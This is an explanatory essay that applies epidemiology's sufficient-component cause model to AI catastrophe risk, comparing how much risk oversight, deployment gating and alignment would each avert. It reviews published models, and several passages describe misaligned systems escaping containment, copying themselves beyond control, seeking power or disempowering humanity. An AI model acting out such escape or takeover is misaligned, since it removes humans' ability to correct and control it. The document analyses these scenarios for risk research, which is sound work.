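# How blocking one shared component can prevent most AI catastrophe risk

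## What does it mean to block one component of a catastrophe?

People who work on AI safety, or who fund or regulate it, have to choose between interventions such as training systems to have better goals, testing them before release, and monitoring them while they run. One natural way to choose is to ask what share of the total risk each intervention would remove. That share can be very high. A catastrophe usually needs several conditions at once, and removing any one of them prevents it. If one condition is present in most of the ways an AI catastrophe could happen, an intervention that removes it would avert most of the risk. Removing a different widespread condition could also avert most of the risk, so the shares for different interventions may add up to more than 100%.

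Epidemiologists have used this reasoning since the 1970s, in what they call the sufficient-component cause model. It applies fairly well to AI, though the fit is loose in a few places.

Here, "catastrophe" means that AI systems contribute to the deaths of a very large number of people, or that humanity permanently loses control of its future to them. This includes cases where a system acts on its own and cases where a person uses it as a tool. A pandemic that a terrorist engineers with an AI system's help counts, and so does a system that takes over infrastructure against its developers' wishes. Job losses, fraud, biased decisions and ordinary accidents don't count, however harmful they are. A broader definition would include more ways for things to go wrong, and might change which conditions are worth removing.

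### Causes come in sets

The American epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman (1976), in *Causes*, offered the model to connect metaphysical ideas of cause with the quantities that epidemiologists measure. He defined a cause as an act, event or state of nature that "initiates or permits" a sequence leading to an effect, alone or together with other causes (quoted in Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2019, *Educational note*). The word "permits" makes the definition broad enough to include conditions that only fail to prevent the effect.

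*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives a test that is easier to apply. A condition that came before a particular case of a disease was a cause of it if, with everything else held fixed, the case would not have happened without that condition or would have happened later. So a condition that only made the disease happen sooner is also a cause, and by the same test, an intervention that only postpones a catastrophe has acted on one of its causes.

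Almost everything has many causes by this test, but people tend to notice one. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with a light switch. Someone turns the switch, the light comes on at once, and the switch looks like the cause. But the light also needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb, and if any of these is missing, turning the switch does nothing. People credit the switch because it is usually the last of these conditions to be met.

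Blocking any one necessary component prevents a catastrophe, whatever order the components come in. In the same way, a room stays dark whether you take out the bulb or leave the switch off.

Rothman and Greenland define a sufficient cause as a set of minimal conditions and events that inevitably produce the outcome. For a light, the set is power, wiring, bulb and switch together. "Minimal" means that every member is needed for the set to produce the outcome, so the colour of the lampshade is not part of the sufficient cause. Each member is a component cause. Epidemiologists draw the set as a pie and its components as slices. For catastrophes, we can use the plainer terms "pathway" for a sufficient cause and "component" for a component cause.

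Most diseases have more than one pathway. Pearce and Vandenbroucke give the example of a heart attack. In a younger woman, the pathway may include smoking and oral contraceptives, while in an older man both may be absent and the pathway may include diabetes and high blood pressure instead. A component can also belong to several pathways, which makes it a shared component.

If a component belongs to every pathway there is, epidemiologists call it a necessary cause. A methods paper, *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, explains this with an example from Rothman. Drinking contaminated water is not enough to give a person cholera, because other factors have to be present as well. But if every pathway to cholera includes contaminated water, then it is a necessary cause, and clean water would end the disease. (Every component is necessary to its own pathway, since the pathway is minimal.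 A necessary cause is necessary to the outcome itself, whichever way the outcome comes about.)

The word "inevitably" is compatible with many smokers never getting lung cancer, because the model treats smoking as one slice of a pie whose other slices differ from person to person. Rothman and Greenland give genetic makeup and earlier experience as examples, and they concede that for biological effects most of the components, sometimes all of them, are unknown. Suzuki (2025), in *Unraveling Causality*, describes the usual practice of including in each pathway one component that stands for everything unspecified or unmeasured. In the model, differences between smokers that look like chance arise because some have that component and others don't. The same device is useful for AI, because any list of the conditions for a catastrophe will be incomplete.

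### Blocking a component that is neither necessary nor sufficient

Blocking a component means removing it or keeping it from arising. Because a pathway is minimal, blocking any one component leaves the pathway incomplete, even if nobody knows what all the others are. That is a large part of the model's appeal for prevention. Public health officials, for example, could act against smoking without fully knowing why some smokers fall ill and others don't.

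It also answers the common objection that a condition is not worth attacking if the bad outcome sometimes happens without it, or if the condition is usually harmless. Most of the causes that epidemiologists have identified fit that description. The philosopher J. L. Mackie analysed this type of cause in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), a decade before Rothman, using the example of a house fire that began with a short circuit. A short circuit is not necessary for a house fire, because many houses burn down without one, and it is not sufficient, because many short circuits happen with nothing flammable nearby. But this house would not have burned that night without the short circuit.

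Rothman and Greenland conclude that removing a cause that isn't necessary for a disease still prevents the cases that depended on it, though other cases will remain. A cause that isn't sufficient produces disease only in combination with others, so removing the other causes would also have prevented those cases.

Blocking a component reliably stops the pathways that contain it, but it prevents the outcome only if no other pathway leads to the same outcome. Suzuki notes that one person may be at risk from no pathway, from one, or from several. If a second pathway is also complete, or about to be, and does not contain the blocked component, the person falls ill anyway.

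Epidemiologists can count cases of a disease, often thousands of them, but no AI catastrophe has happened, and there might only ever be one. The same logic therefore has to be applied to possible futures instead of cases. Blocking a component lowers the probability of catastrophe by the total probability of the futures in which a pathway containing that component would have been completed and no pathway without it would have been. The evidence is much thinner than for disease, because researchers have to infer the pathways from argument, experiments and smaller incidents instead of from actual cases.

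### Phenylketonuria, a genetic disease that diet prevents

Phenylketonuria is an inherited condition in which the body cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a building block of protein found in most ordinary diets. The phenylalanine builds up and damages the developing brain, which can cause severe intellectual disability. Rothman and Greenland point out that a suitable diet prevents the disability, even though textbooks treat phenylketonuria as a classic genetic disease.

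Pearce and Vandenbroucke explain how both things can be true. The disability requires both the genes and a diet high in phenylalanine. But nearly everyone eats that diet and only a few people carry the genes, so the genes account for virtually all the variation in who falls ill. If everyone carried the genes and only a few people ate that diet, doctors would call the same illness dietary, even though the biology would be identical.

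The component that varies draws attention, but a good target is a component that somebody can change, which may be a different one. Pearce and Vandenbroucke sort causes into fixed states such as genes, states that can change such as obesity, and events such as smoking. They note that for phenylketonuria, changing the diet is practical but changing the genes currently is not. They add that gene therapy may one day let doctors modify a state that is now fixed.

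Investigators of an AI catastrophe would probably make the same mistake. They would look for whatever was unusual, such as the one malicious user or the one system with a strange goal. Conditions that held everywhere, like easy access to powerful systems or a lack of monitoring, would look like background, much as protein does in phenylketonuria. AI developers cannot eliminate malice, but they can decide who gets access to a system and what happens when somebody misuses it.

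This example shows that the easiest component to block can be one that hardly anyone thinks of as the cause, but not that this is typical. Phenylketonuria is an unusually favorable case because, unlike with AI, there are two main components, and doctors understand both and know whom to treat.

### A failed safeguard is a component too

Most of the components so far have been things that are present, like a gene or a short circuit, but the absence of something can also be a component. *The Epidemiologic Approach to Causation*, an undated set of teaching slides, lists both harmful exposures and "the lack of a preventive exposure" as possible components. Suzuki's notation distinguishes pathways that require an exposure, pathways that require its absence, and pathways that operate with or without it.

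Rothman and Greenland give an example in which a head injury permanently damages a person's balance. Many years later, the person walks along an icy path in a strong wind, falls, and breaks a hip. The old injury, the ice, the wind and the lack of a handrail are all components of the cause. The lack of a handrail counts because the person might have stayed upright with a rail to hold.

An AI system can contribute to a mass killing or a seizure of power only if nobody stops it in time. That condition is one component of the pathway to catastrophe, as a missing handrail can be one component of a fall. A safeguard works by making the condition false. More generally, a safety intervention tries to prevent one of the conditions that a catastrophe requires.

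The claim that every pathway to catastrophe lacks the same safeguard is informative only if the safeguard is described precisely. Every catastrophe is, by definition, one that nobody stopped in time, so a vaguely described safeguard can be missing from every pathway and appear to remove all the risk if supplied. Rothman and Greenland face a version of this problem with smoking, which they call too imprecise a term for a causal description until somebody says what kind of smoke, how the smoker inhales it, and for how long. Similarly, "nobody stops the system" becomes informative once we specify who is watching, what they can see, how quickly they can act, and what they can shut off. We can then ask whether the safeguard would have worked in a given pathway, and the answer can be no.

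### Oversight, deployment gating and alignment

Oversight means watching what AI systems and their users do, and stopping harmful action before it causes damage. The watcher may be a person, or another AI system that scans the first one's activity and raises an alarm. The component oversight blocks is the lack of anyone to stop a harmful action that is already under way.

Deployment gating means withholding a system from release, or from wider access, until it passes set checks, such as a test of whether it can give useful help to someone building a biological weapon. It blocks a different condition, which is that a dangerous system is available to people or in places through which it can do harm.

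Alignment means giving a system goals and dispositions that do not lead it to pursue harmful ends. It blocks one component of a catastrophe, the system's own pursuit of such ends.

Alignment, gating and oversight can all act on the same pathway. Suppose a company releases a very capable system that picked up an unintended aim during training, and customers connect it to their networks. In pursuit of that aim, the system copies itself onto machines outside anyone's control and goes on to cause mass deaths. Alignment would have removed the unintended aim. Gating might have kept the system off the customers' networks, if the checks were good enough to reveal the danger. Oversight could have caught the copying as it happened. Any one of these, if it worked, would have been enough to prevent the deaths, even though they would have acted months or years apart. The model allows for this gap, as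 it did with the head injury and the icy path.

Whether the same components appear in quite different pathways is a separate, factual question. One such pathway begins with a malicious user and a perfectly obedient system.

The model's assumption that everything else stays fixed is more doubtful for AI than for disease. When a child with phenylketonuria goes on the right diet, the genes do not adapt to get around it. But a terrorist whose account an AI company closes may open another or switch to a different company's system, and a capable AI system that expects people to monitor one channel might use an unmonitored one. Blocking a component in a single place may therefore leave the pathway open. The terrorist's pathway is closed only if every system that could give him the same help is out of his reach or monitored closely enough for somebody to stop him.

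## Why can several interventions each claim to avert most of the same risk?

An intervention's solo share is the fraction of catastrophe risk that it would avert if it acted alone and worked perfectly. Suppose an intervention blocks some component, X. Its solo share is then

> P(a catastrophe happens, and every completed pathway contains X) ÷ P(a catastrophe happens)

where P stands for the probability of something happening within a fixed period, such as the next fifty years. The word "every" is there because, as the previous section explained, blocking X is no help if a pathway without X is also complete. A pathway also counts as completed if its last component would have fallen into place later in the period, had an earlier catastrophe not come first.

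Epidemiologists call this quantity an attributable fraction. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) gives the standard formula as the probability of disease in the whole population minus the probability among people without the risk factor, all divided by the probability in the whole population. This formula gives the same answer as the fraction above if removing X changes nothing else. Once X is gone, the only catastrophes left are those with a completed pathway that lacks X. So the drop in probability equals the probability that a catastrophe happens and every completed pathway contains X, which is the numerator of the fraction above.

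Levine mainly objects that people quote attributable fractions without saying what intervention could remove the cause and change nothing else. In her example, persuading people to eat and exercise differently would reduce obesity, and so would widespread liposuction, but the two would not prevent the same number of deaths. Similarly, an AI developer could stop people from misusing its system by screening customers or by shutting the product down. Both block the same component, but they have very different side effects, which a solo share doesn't include.

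### Five made-up pathways

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the future could go in 1,000 equally likely ways, 100 of which include an AI catastrophe. For now, each catastrophe results from exactly one completed pathway.

| Pathway | Futures | Oversight blocks it? | Gating blocks it? | Alignment blocks it? | Interventions that would each have been enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
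| 1. A released system with harmful goals goes unstopped | 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 2. A system with harmful goals goes unstopped inside its developer, before release | 15 | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| 3. Misuse of a released system goes unstopped | 20 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| 4. Thieves steal a system and misuse it | 5 | No | No | No | 0 |
| 5. People gradually lose control through the wide release of systems that do as asked | 10 | No | Yes | No | 1 |
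| Total, or solo share | 100 | 85% | 80% | 65% | |

Oversight blocks misuse of a released system and the pathways that involve systems with harmful goals, whether or not the developer has released them. It does nothing about a stolen system, because the thieves run it on their own machines, where nobody else is watching. It also fails against gradual loss of control, because no single action looks harmful enough to stop.

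Gating blocks the three pathways that begin with a release. It cannot help when harm starts inside the developer or someone steals the system. Alignment blocks the two pathways that depend on a system's harmful goals. An aligned system in this example still does what its user asks, so alignment doesn't prevent misuse.

In this example, each intervention always works on the pathways it covers. No real intervention would, and a later section drops that assumption. The example still shows how three teams could each truthfully say that their own work would avert most of the risk.

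### Why the shares add up to 230%

The three shares are 85%, 80% and 65%, and they add up to 230%. That looks like a mistake, since nobody can avert more than all of the risk. But the shares overlap. All three of them include the 50 futures in which a released system with harmful goals goes unstopped, because any one of the interventions would have prevented those catastrophes. Adding the shares therefore counts each catastrophe once for every intervention that would have been enough to prevent it:

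> (50×3 + 15×2 + 20×2 + 5×0 + 10×1) ÷ 100 = 230 ÷ 100 = 2.3

So the sum of the shares is the average number of interventions per catastrophe that would each have prevented it alone. In this example, the sum is 2.3 out of a possible 3.

The same identity holds for any set of interventions and any set of pathways. In a table with a row for each catastrophe and a column for each intervention, a cell is 1 if the intervention would have prevented the catastrophe by itself, and 0 if not. An intervention's solo share is the average of its column. The sum of the column averages equals the average of the row totals, and a row's total is the number of interventions that would each have been enough to prevent that catastrophe.

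The sum therefore depends heavily on how many interventions are listed. Rothman and Greenland say that the sum of disease attributable to different causes "has no upper limit". In the table, for example, all five pathways need an AI system capable of enormous damage. Never building such a system would block all five, so this intervention has a solo share of 100%. Adding it to the list raises the total from 230% to 330% without changing the risk. A large total means only that many of the listed interventions could each have prevented the same catastrophes.

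Even a share of 100% can come from a broad definition alone. Rothman and Greenland recall a widely publicized claim in 1960 that environmental factors cause as much as 90% of cancer, and they argue that the figure was too low. If "environment" means everything that isn't genetic, then some part of the environment is in every pathway to every disease, and its share is 100%. By the same reasoning, the share for genes is also 100%.

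In a more extreme example from Levine, someone could treat being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer and report an attributable fraction of 100%, which would not help anyone prevent the disease. "AI safety measures", taken as a single intervention, would also have a share close to 100% because the category is so broad, like the vaguely described safeguard in the previous section.

In medicine, too, the shares of cases that different interventions would prevent can add up to more than 100%. In a hypothetical table by Rothman and Greenland, people who both smoke and drink get head and neck cancer at a rate of 12 cases per 100,000 person-years, compared with 3 for people who only drink and 4 for people who only smoke. Among people who do both, removing smoking would prevent 9 of every 12 cases (75%), and removing alcohol would prevent 8 (67%). These shares add up to 142% because some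 cases require both smoking and alcohol.

Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* mentions a continuing debate about whether the fractions from a single statistical model may add up to more than 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* treats sums over 100% as a problem to solve and proposes "causal pie weights" that add up to exactly 100%.

Weights like these can be a reasonable way to divide credit, but somebody has to choose the rule. Greenland and Robins (1988) explain in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* that courts face this choice when they award damages. Suppose a smoker who worked with asbestos gets lung cancer. If each party responsible for an exposure pays that exposure's attributable fraction of the loss, the patient can collect more than the whole loss. Greenland and Robins suggest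 fixing what proportion each party pays for the cancers that needed both exposures, and they add that choosing the proportion is a legal problem, not a scientific one. A funder who wants to split credit between oversight and alignment faces the same kind of choice. The solo share avoids it by measuring only what would happen if one intervention were present without the others.

### "If oversight takes 85%, only 15% is left"

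In the example, oversight alone would avert 85% of the risk, and gating alone would avert 80%. The most common mistake with solo shares is to subtract them from 100%, which would wrongly limit gating to 15%.

The argument is close to a true claim about how much gating adds to existing safeguards. If perfect oversight were already in place, gating could add no more than 15 percentage points, and in the example it would add 10. That limit depends on oversight already working, so it doesn't apply to gating alone or in a world where oversight turns out not to work.

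Scientists made this mistake in a public dispute in the 1970s about how much cancer people get from their jobs. Rothman and Greenland describe an unpublished government paper that put the figure as high as 40%. Critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol each cause a certain percentage of cancer, and that together they leave far less than 40% for work. Rothman and Greenland call this reply a fallacy because it assumes that each case of cancer has a single cause. Somebody who smokes and works with asbestos may get a cancer that would not have developed without both exposures.

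The paper they describe is *Estimates of the Fraction of Cancer in the United States Related to Occupational Factors* (Bridbord, Decoufle and colleagues, 1978), by scientists from three US federal health institutes. Its claims are a little more careful than the 40% figure suggests. It calls estimates of "at least 20%" more reasonable than the usual 1% to 5%, and says national cancer statistics are consistent with anything up to 20–40%.

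Bridbord and colleagues had already noticed the subtraction argument, and they quote an example from a researcher named Cole. In 1977 he reasoned that smoking causes 90% of lung cancer and that work plays little or no part in breast or colon cancer. These and a few other cancers with little connection to work account for about half of cancer deaths. He assumed that work causes less than a quarter of the other half, and concluded that it causes at most about 15% of cancer deaths in men. Bridbord and colleagues object that a cancer related to smoking can also be related to work. Their best evidence was that asbestos and cigarette smoke together cause many lung cancers that people had attributed to smoking alone. They note that accurate percentages for each cause would add up to well over 100.

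They were right about the logic, but that didn't make their own estimate right. By 1980 the British government was telling a member of parliament that scientists in both countries had severely criticised the study's methods, according to the record in UK Parliament's *occupationally related cancers*. The government's own position was that nobody could give a reliable percentage, partly because several factors often combine to cause a cancer. (That reason is weaker than it sounds. Smoking and alcohol combine too, and their shares in Rothman and Greenland's table are perfectly definite. They just don't add up to 100%.)

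In a 1981 report commissioned by the US government, the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto attributed 4% of US cancer deaths to occupational causes, with a plausible range of 2% to 8%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 1978 paper was forecasting later decades, but the gap is large. So the critics used a bad argument against a number that was probably too high. People who argue about AI risk could easily do the same. The subtraction argument against the claim that an intervention would avert 80% of the risk can be wrong while the 80% is also wrong, for example because someone has overestimated how often the component is present.

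Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health as...*, traces how readers misused Doll and Peto's percentages for the causes of cancer. Doll and Peto knew that a cancer could have several causes and warned readers not to add the percentages together. But the best estimates in their table came to 97%, which looked like a complete breakdown, and readers added them despite the warning. When Peto reprinted the table in 1985 with almost the same figures, he gave the total as "200 or more" and explained in a footnote that the listed figures added up to about 100 by coincidence.

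Krieger's other case is a 2015 study by Tomasetti and Vogelstein, which found that cancer is more common in tissues whose stem cells divide more often, with a correlation of 0.81. The square of the correlation is about 65%, which they took to mean that chance errors in cell division explain about two thirds of the differences in cancer risk between tissues, leaving only a third for environment and inheritance.

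Two other scientists, Weinberg and Zaykin, replied with a thought experiment. Suppose a chemical doubled the rate of every cancer across the whole US population. Half of all cases would then be due to the chemical, but the correlation would stay the same because every tissue's rate would have gone up by the same factor. The two-thirds figure describes differences between tissues, so it doesn't limit how many cancers people could prevent.

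In AI, the subtraction mistake is most likely to come from breakdowns of risk by type. In the five-pathway example, we could sort the 100 catastrophes into 65 from systems with harmful goals, 25 from misuse and 10 from gradual loss of control. This sorting is valid, and the numbers add up to 100 because each catastrophe goes into one category. Alignment would prevent the 65, but oversight would also prevent all of them, along with most of the misuse. A reader would therefore be wrong to conclude that all work other than alignment addresses only the remaining 35.

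*On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* criticises the Global Burden of Disease study on similar grounds. That study assigns each loss of health to a single cause, which gives the false impression that the causes are independent. Removing one would rarely avert exactly the loss listed next to it. A list of risk types can show how catastrophes would look, but finding out what an intervention would prevent requires going through the pathways one at a time.

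### Backup pathways

So far, each catastrophe has had one completed pathway behind it. Sometimes a second pathway would lead to the same outcome if the first failed. Suppose that in 10 of the 50 futures where a released system with harmful goals goes unstopped, thieves have also stolen a system and would have caused a catastrophe with it a few months later. None of the three interventions blocks the theft, so if oversight stopped the released system in one of these 10 futures, the thieves would still cause a catastrophe.

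The share of catastrophes that each intervention would avert alone falls by 10 points, to 75% for oversight, 70% for gating and 55% for alignment, so the sum of the shares falls from 230% to 200%. The number of catastrophes and the pathway that comes first in each one stay the same.

A backup can affect some interventions more than others. Suppose the backup in those 10 futures were misuse of a released system instead of a stolen one. Oversight and gating also block misuse of released systems, so they would keep their 85% and 80%, while alignment would still fall to 55%. An intervention's share falls only when the backup pathway lacks the component that the intervention blocks, so interventions that cover several kinds of pathway are less likely to lose share.

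*Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) gives a medical example of the same effect. In its invented study, 100 people have a gene deletion, and 100 others are identical except that they lack it. After twelve years, 5 people in the first group have liver cancer and 3 in the second. The deletion contributed to 3 of the 5 cancers, but one of those 3 people would have had cancer by the end of the study anyway, because they later acquired everything needed for a different pathway (hepatitis C, alcohol and an unnamed third factor). So the deletion helped cause 60% of the cancers in its group, but removing its effect would have averted only 40%.

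They also show that backups become more common when pathways share components. Suppose everyone in the study has the exposure being studied, and each other component is present in 40% of people, independently of the rest. If one pathway needs the exposure plus component A, and a backup needs components B and C, then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4% of people, will complete both. If the backup instead needs A and B, then 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, will complete both.

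Shared components can strengthen or weaken the case for an intervention. Blocking a component that two pathways share stops both. But if the intervention leaves another shared component in place, blocking only one pathway is less useful, because that component is already available to the other. All five pathways in the example depend on very capable AI systems. In a future where such systems exist and are widely used, several pathways may be close to completion at once, and an intervention that blocks only one or two could avert much less risk than its share suggests.

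Backups matter more as the total risk goes up. Suppose there are two independent pathways with no components in common. If each has a 10% chance of being complete, the chance of catastrophe is 19%, and the chance that only the first pathway is complete is 9%. A component of that pathway therefore has a solo share of about 47% (9/19). If each pathway has a 50% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 75% and the solo share drops to 33%. All else being equal, someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely should therefore expect smaller solo shares than someone who thinks it is very unlikely.

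Every catastrophe could have two completed pathways with nothing in common, and then every solo share would be zero. So Krieger's statement that the shares of several causes must add up to more than 100% is too strong. Levine's claim that they usually do is safer.

### Playing a part in a catastrophe and being needed for it

Greenland and Robins distinguish two quantities that textbooks had been calling by the same name. The *etiologic fraction* is the proportion of cases in which the exposure played a causal part. The *excess fraction* is the proportion that would not have happened by a given time without the exposure. The solo share is an excess fraction. In their example, a machine gun kills a soldier ten seconds before an artillery shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death, so the death counts toward the etiologic fraction. But if the shell would have killed him anyway,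 stopping the bullet would have given him only ten more seconds, so his death doesn't count toward the excess fraction at any time after the explosion.

The choice of period can change the answer completely. Greenland and Robins take people born in 1860 who developed rabies, which was then always fatal. Rabies caused all of their deaths, yet its excess fraction over 120 years is zero, because they would all have died by then even without rabies. A safety measure that only delays a catastrophe has the same problem. If gating held back a dangerous system for three years and the system then caused the catastrophe anyway, gating would get full credit over two years and none over fifty. Three more years to prepare could be very valuable, which is one reason to look at other measures alongside the solo share.

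Epidemiologists can estimate an excess fraction by comparing exposed people with similar people who weren't exposed. No such comparison exists for AI catastrophes, so anyone who wants to estimate a solo share has to work from imagined scenarios. A scenario usually describes one way things go wrong and ends with the catastrophe. It rarely covers what would have happened next if somebody had stopped it.

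Counting the scenarios that lacked oversight therefore gives a number closer to the etiologic fraction, which is at least as large as the excess fraction and may be much larger. In the version of the example with a stolen system as backup, the lack of oversight still plays a part in 85 of the 100 catastrophes, but oversight would avert only 75. When people use lists of scenarios to estimate how much risk one intervention would avert alone, their estimates are probably too high. To know by how much, we would also have to ask what else was about to go wrong in each scenario.

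## Do the ways an AI catastrophe could happen really share components?

In the five-pathway example, oversight reaches 85% because a lack of oversight is part of three pathways, and those three account for most of the catastrophes. The example is invented, including that overlap. The main evidence on whether real pathways overlap as much comes from researchers who have tried to model how an AI catastrophe would happen.

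Some of the models include conditions that every catastrophe has to meet, and the argument depends on such conditions. But a condition may seem universal only because the modellers considered one kind of catastrophe, or because they described the condition so loosely that every catastrophe meets it.

### Models of a single kind of catastrophe

One early model is a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to study how things like nuclear power plants could fail. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, put the catastrophe at the top of the tree and the events and conditions that could lead to it underneath. Logic gates connect the levels. An AND gate connects components of the same pathway, so the event above it happens only if everything directly below it happens. An OR gate connects alternative pathways, any one of which is enough for the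 event above to happen.

In Barrett and Baum's scenario, people build a "seed" AI that can improve itself, and it does so until it becomes a superintelligence, meaning a system significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The superintelligence gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a disaster such as human extinction. Six conditions must all hold for this to happen, and Barrett and Baum include five interventions that act on some of them.

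| Condition | Interventions drawn as acting on it |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence | None |
| Somebody creates a seed AI | Boards that review risky research |
| Containment fails | Review boards, human enhancement, confinement, enforcement by other AIs |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | Encouraging safety research |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | None |
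| Nothing deters the superintelligence from acting unsafely | None |

(They offer the interventions only as illustrations, so "None" doesn't mean that nothing could help.)

All six conditions are necessary in this model, so each has a solo share of 100%. None of the five interventions reaches 100%, because there are OR gates lower in the tree. For example, a superintelligence may be uncontained because its developers never tried to contain it or because it escaped. Review boards could require developers to try, but that doesn't help if the system escapes. Confinement, such as a design that lets the system only answer questions, makes escape harder but does nothing if developers don't use it. Similarly, human enhancement, such as brain-computer interfaces, might let people keep up with a slow takeoff, but a fast one would leave even enhanced people behind.

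The same problem affects the creation of a seed AI. The tree has several routes to one, including a system with roughly human-level general intelligence, a specialist in AI research, and an emulation of a whole human brain. Review boards would have to stop all of them. Barrett and Baum suggest that boards might do better against designs that need large, dedicated projects than against an AI that emerges from existing networks. Brain emulation is easier to stop in one respect. The tree joins scanning, translation and simulation with an AND gate, so preventing any one of them is enough. But the other routes would still be open. A condition can therefore be necessary for catastrophe even if no available intervention reliably removes it.

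It can also be unclear whether an AND gate or an OR gate is correct. Barrett and Baum write in one sentence that containment fails if either limits on the takeoff or containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but in the next that both must fail. Only the second version fits their definition of containment as any measure that keeps the AI from gaining its decisive advantage.

The gates for the AI's goals are deliberately labelled "AND/OR?", which leaves open how the possible protections combine. Developers might give a seed AI safe goals, goals that stay stable as it improves, openness to correction, or some other protection. Any one of these may be enough, since an AI that accepts correction may not need safe goals at the start. Or all of them may be needed, since safe goals are little use if they change during the takeoff. With four measures, each having an independent 50% chance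 of working, the attempt to make the AI's goals safe would fail 1 time in 16 if any one were enough, and 15 times in 16 if all four were needed.

The six conditions are necessary only for this kind of catastrophe. A terrorist who uses an obedient system to make a biological weapon doesn't need a superintelligence with unsafe goals. Barrett and Baum also assume, for the sake of the model, that losing control to a superintelligence isn't a catastrophe in itself. Under the first section's definition, permanent loss of control is a catastrophe even if the superintelligence has kind goals, so the last three conditions in the table would no longer be necessary.

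### Six premises multiplied together

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, assigns probabilities to a similar chain of conditions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimates how likely AI systems are to permanently disempower humanity by 2070 because they seek power in ways nobody intended. The probability of each condition assumes that the earlier ones are true.

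| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capabilities that can plan and understand their strategic situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still seem attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
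| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Halving any one of the six probabilities while leaving the others unchanged would cut the product to about 2.6%, whether that probability started at 95% or 40%. Reducing any one of them to zero would remove all of this risk, so each premise has a solo share of 100%, and the six shares add up to 600%.

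In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. That roughly doubled the risk an intervention could remove, but blocking any one premise would still remove all of it. This is true of any single chain of necessary conditions, whatever the total risk.

The halving rule depends on the other five probabilities staying the same, and they might not. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody feels the need to ban more powerful systems. By 2040, developers have built a system that can get around the safety technology, and it destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned further development in time. In Carlsmith's terms, making the fourth premise less likely could make the fifth more likely in the cases that remain. Cappelen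 and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing a particular accident may hardly change the chance of a ban.

Carlsmith's estimate, like the fault tree, leaves out catastrophes that begin with a malicious user. Each of his premises is necessary for power-seeking systems to disempower humanity, but his model doesn't show that they're necessary for AI catastrophe in general.

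### Four layers, any one of which is enough

Cappelen and colleagues, who are philosophers, try to cover more ground by classifying the ways humanity could survive. The argument they examine has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and there are two main ways for each to be false:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
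- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make them extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

Any one of these layers would be enough. So destruction requires all four to fail, and the failure of each layer is a component of every pathway. Each layer, if it worked, would have a solo share of 100%. (Multiplying the chances that the layers fail gives an estimate of the total risk, which a later section discusses.)

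This would strongly support the idea that pathways share components if it held for every route to destruction. Cappelen and colleagues name a rogue AI and misuse by a terrorist group as two of the most prominent routes. They define a technical plateau strictly enough to rule out both. A ban would also rule out both if it covered every system that would be dangerous in a terrorist's hands.

Alignment is harder to fit. Cappelen and colleagues define it by the system's own goals, so a system that cares only about obscure mathematics would count as aligned, as long as it has no reason to destroy humanity. The definition is less clear for a system that does whatever its user asks, when the user is a terrorist. If following the order gives the system the terrorist's goal, then alignment has to include refusing some users. If it doesn't, the system can be aligned and humanity can still be destroyed.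 Oversight has the same problem, because it only detects and disables systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

The four-layer taxonomy also counts some unusual kinds of survival as oversight. Rescue by God, aliens or whoever runs the simulation we live in is a very special case, and several misaligned AIs holding each other in check is a limiting case. This is reasonable, since every way of surviving has to fit into one of the layers. But the solo share of "oversight" in this sense is 100% partly because the category includes rescues that no monitoring team could arrange.

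### Models with separate routes

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), sort the risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks (such as accidents and leaks) and rogue AIs. The only component that all four seem to require is a sufficiently capable AI system. Rogue AI doesn't require a malicious person, and a terrorist could misuse a system built by a careful company with no competitors.

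However, one pathway can involve several of the four categories. The same overview describes how a race could lead a company to spend too little on security, so that one of its systems leaks and someone uses it to do harm. Race, organisational failure and malicious use are all components of that pathway, and blocking any one of them would prevent the catastrophe. So pathways can share components that a list of categories doesn't show. A race could also make several kinds of catastrophe more likely without being necessary for any of those kinds. Ending the race would then prevent the individual catastrophes that depended on it, but we can't tell from the categories alone how many those are.

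Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, come closer to listing components by pathway. They name the factors behind four types of pathway: autonomous misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment. Three factors appear in all four:

- how capable the AI is
- its access to the outside world
- how weak the safeguards are.

Other factors, such as the system's autonomy and its ability to keep operating, appear only in the pathway where a misaligned system acts for itself.

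Sienicki and Sienicki present their lists as factors to investigate, so the lists don't establish that capability, access and weak safeguards are the three shared components. They also warn against multiplying all the factors together, because a zero for any one factor would then make the whole risk zero. Multiplying them assumes that every factor is necessary, which they think needs a separate justification for each pathway.

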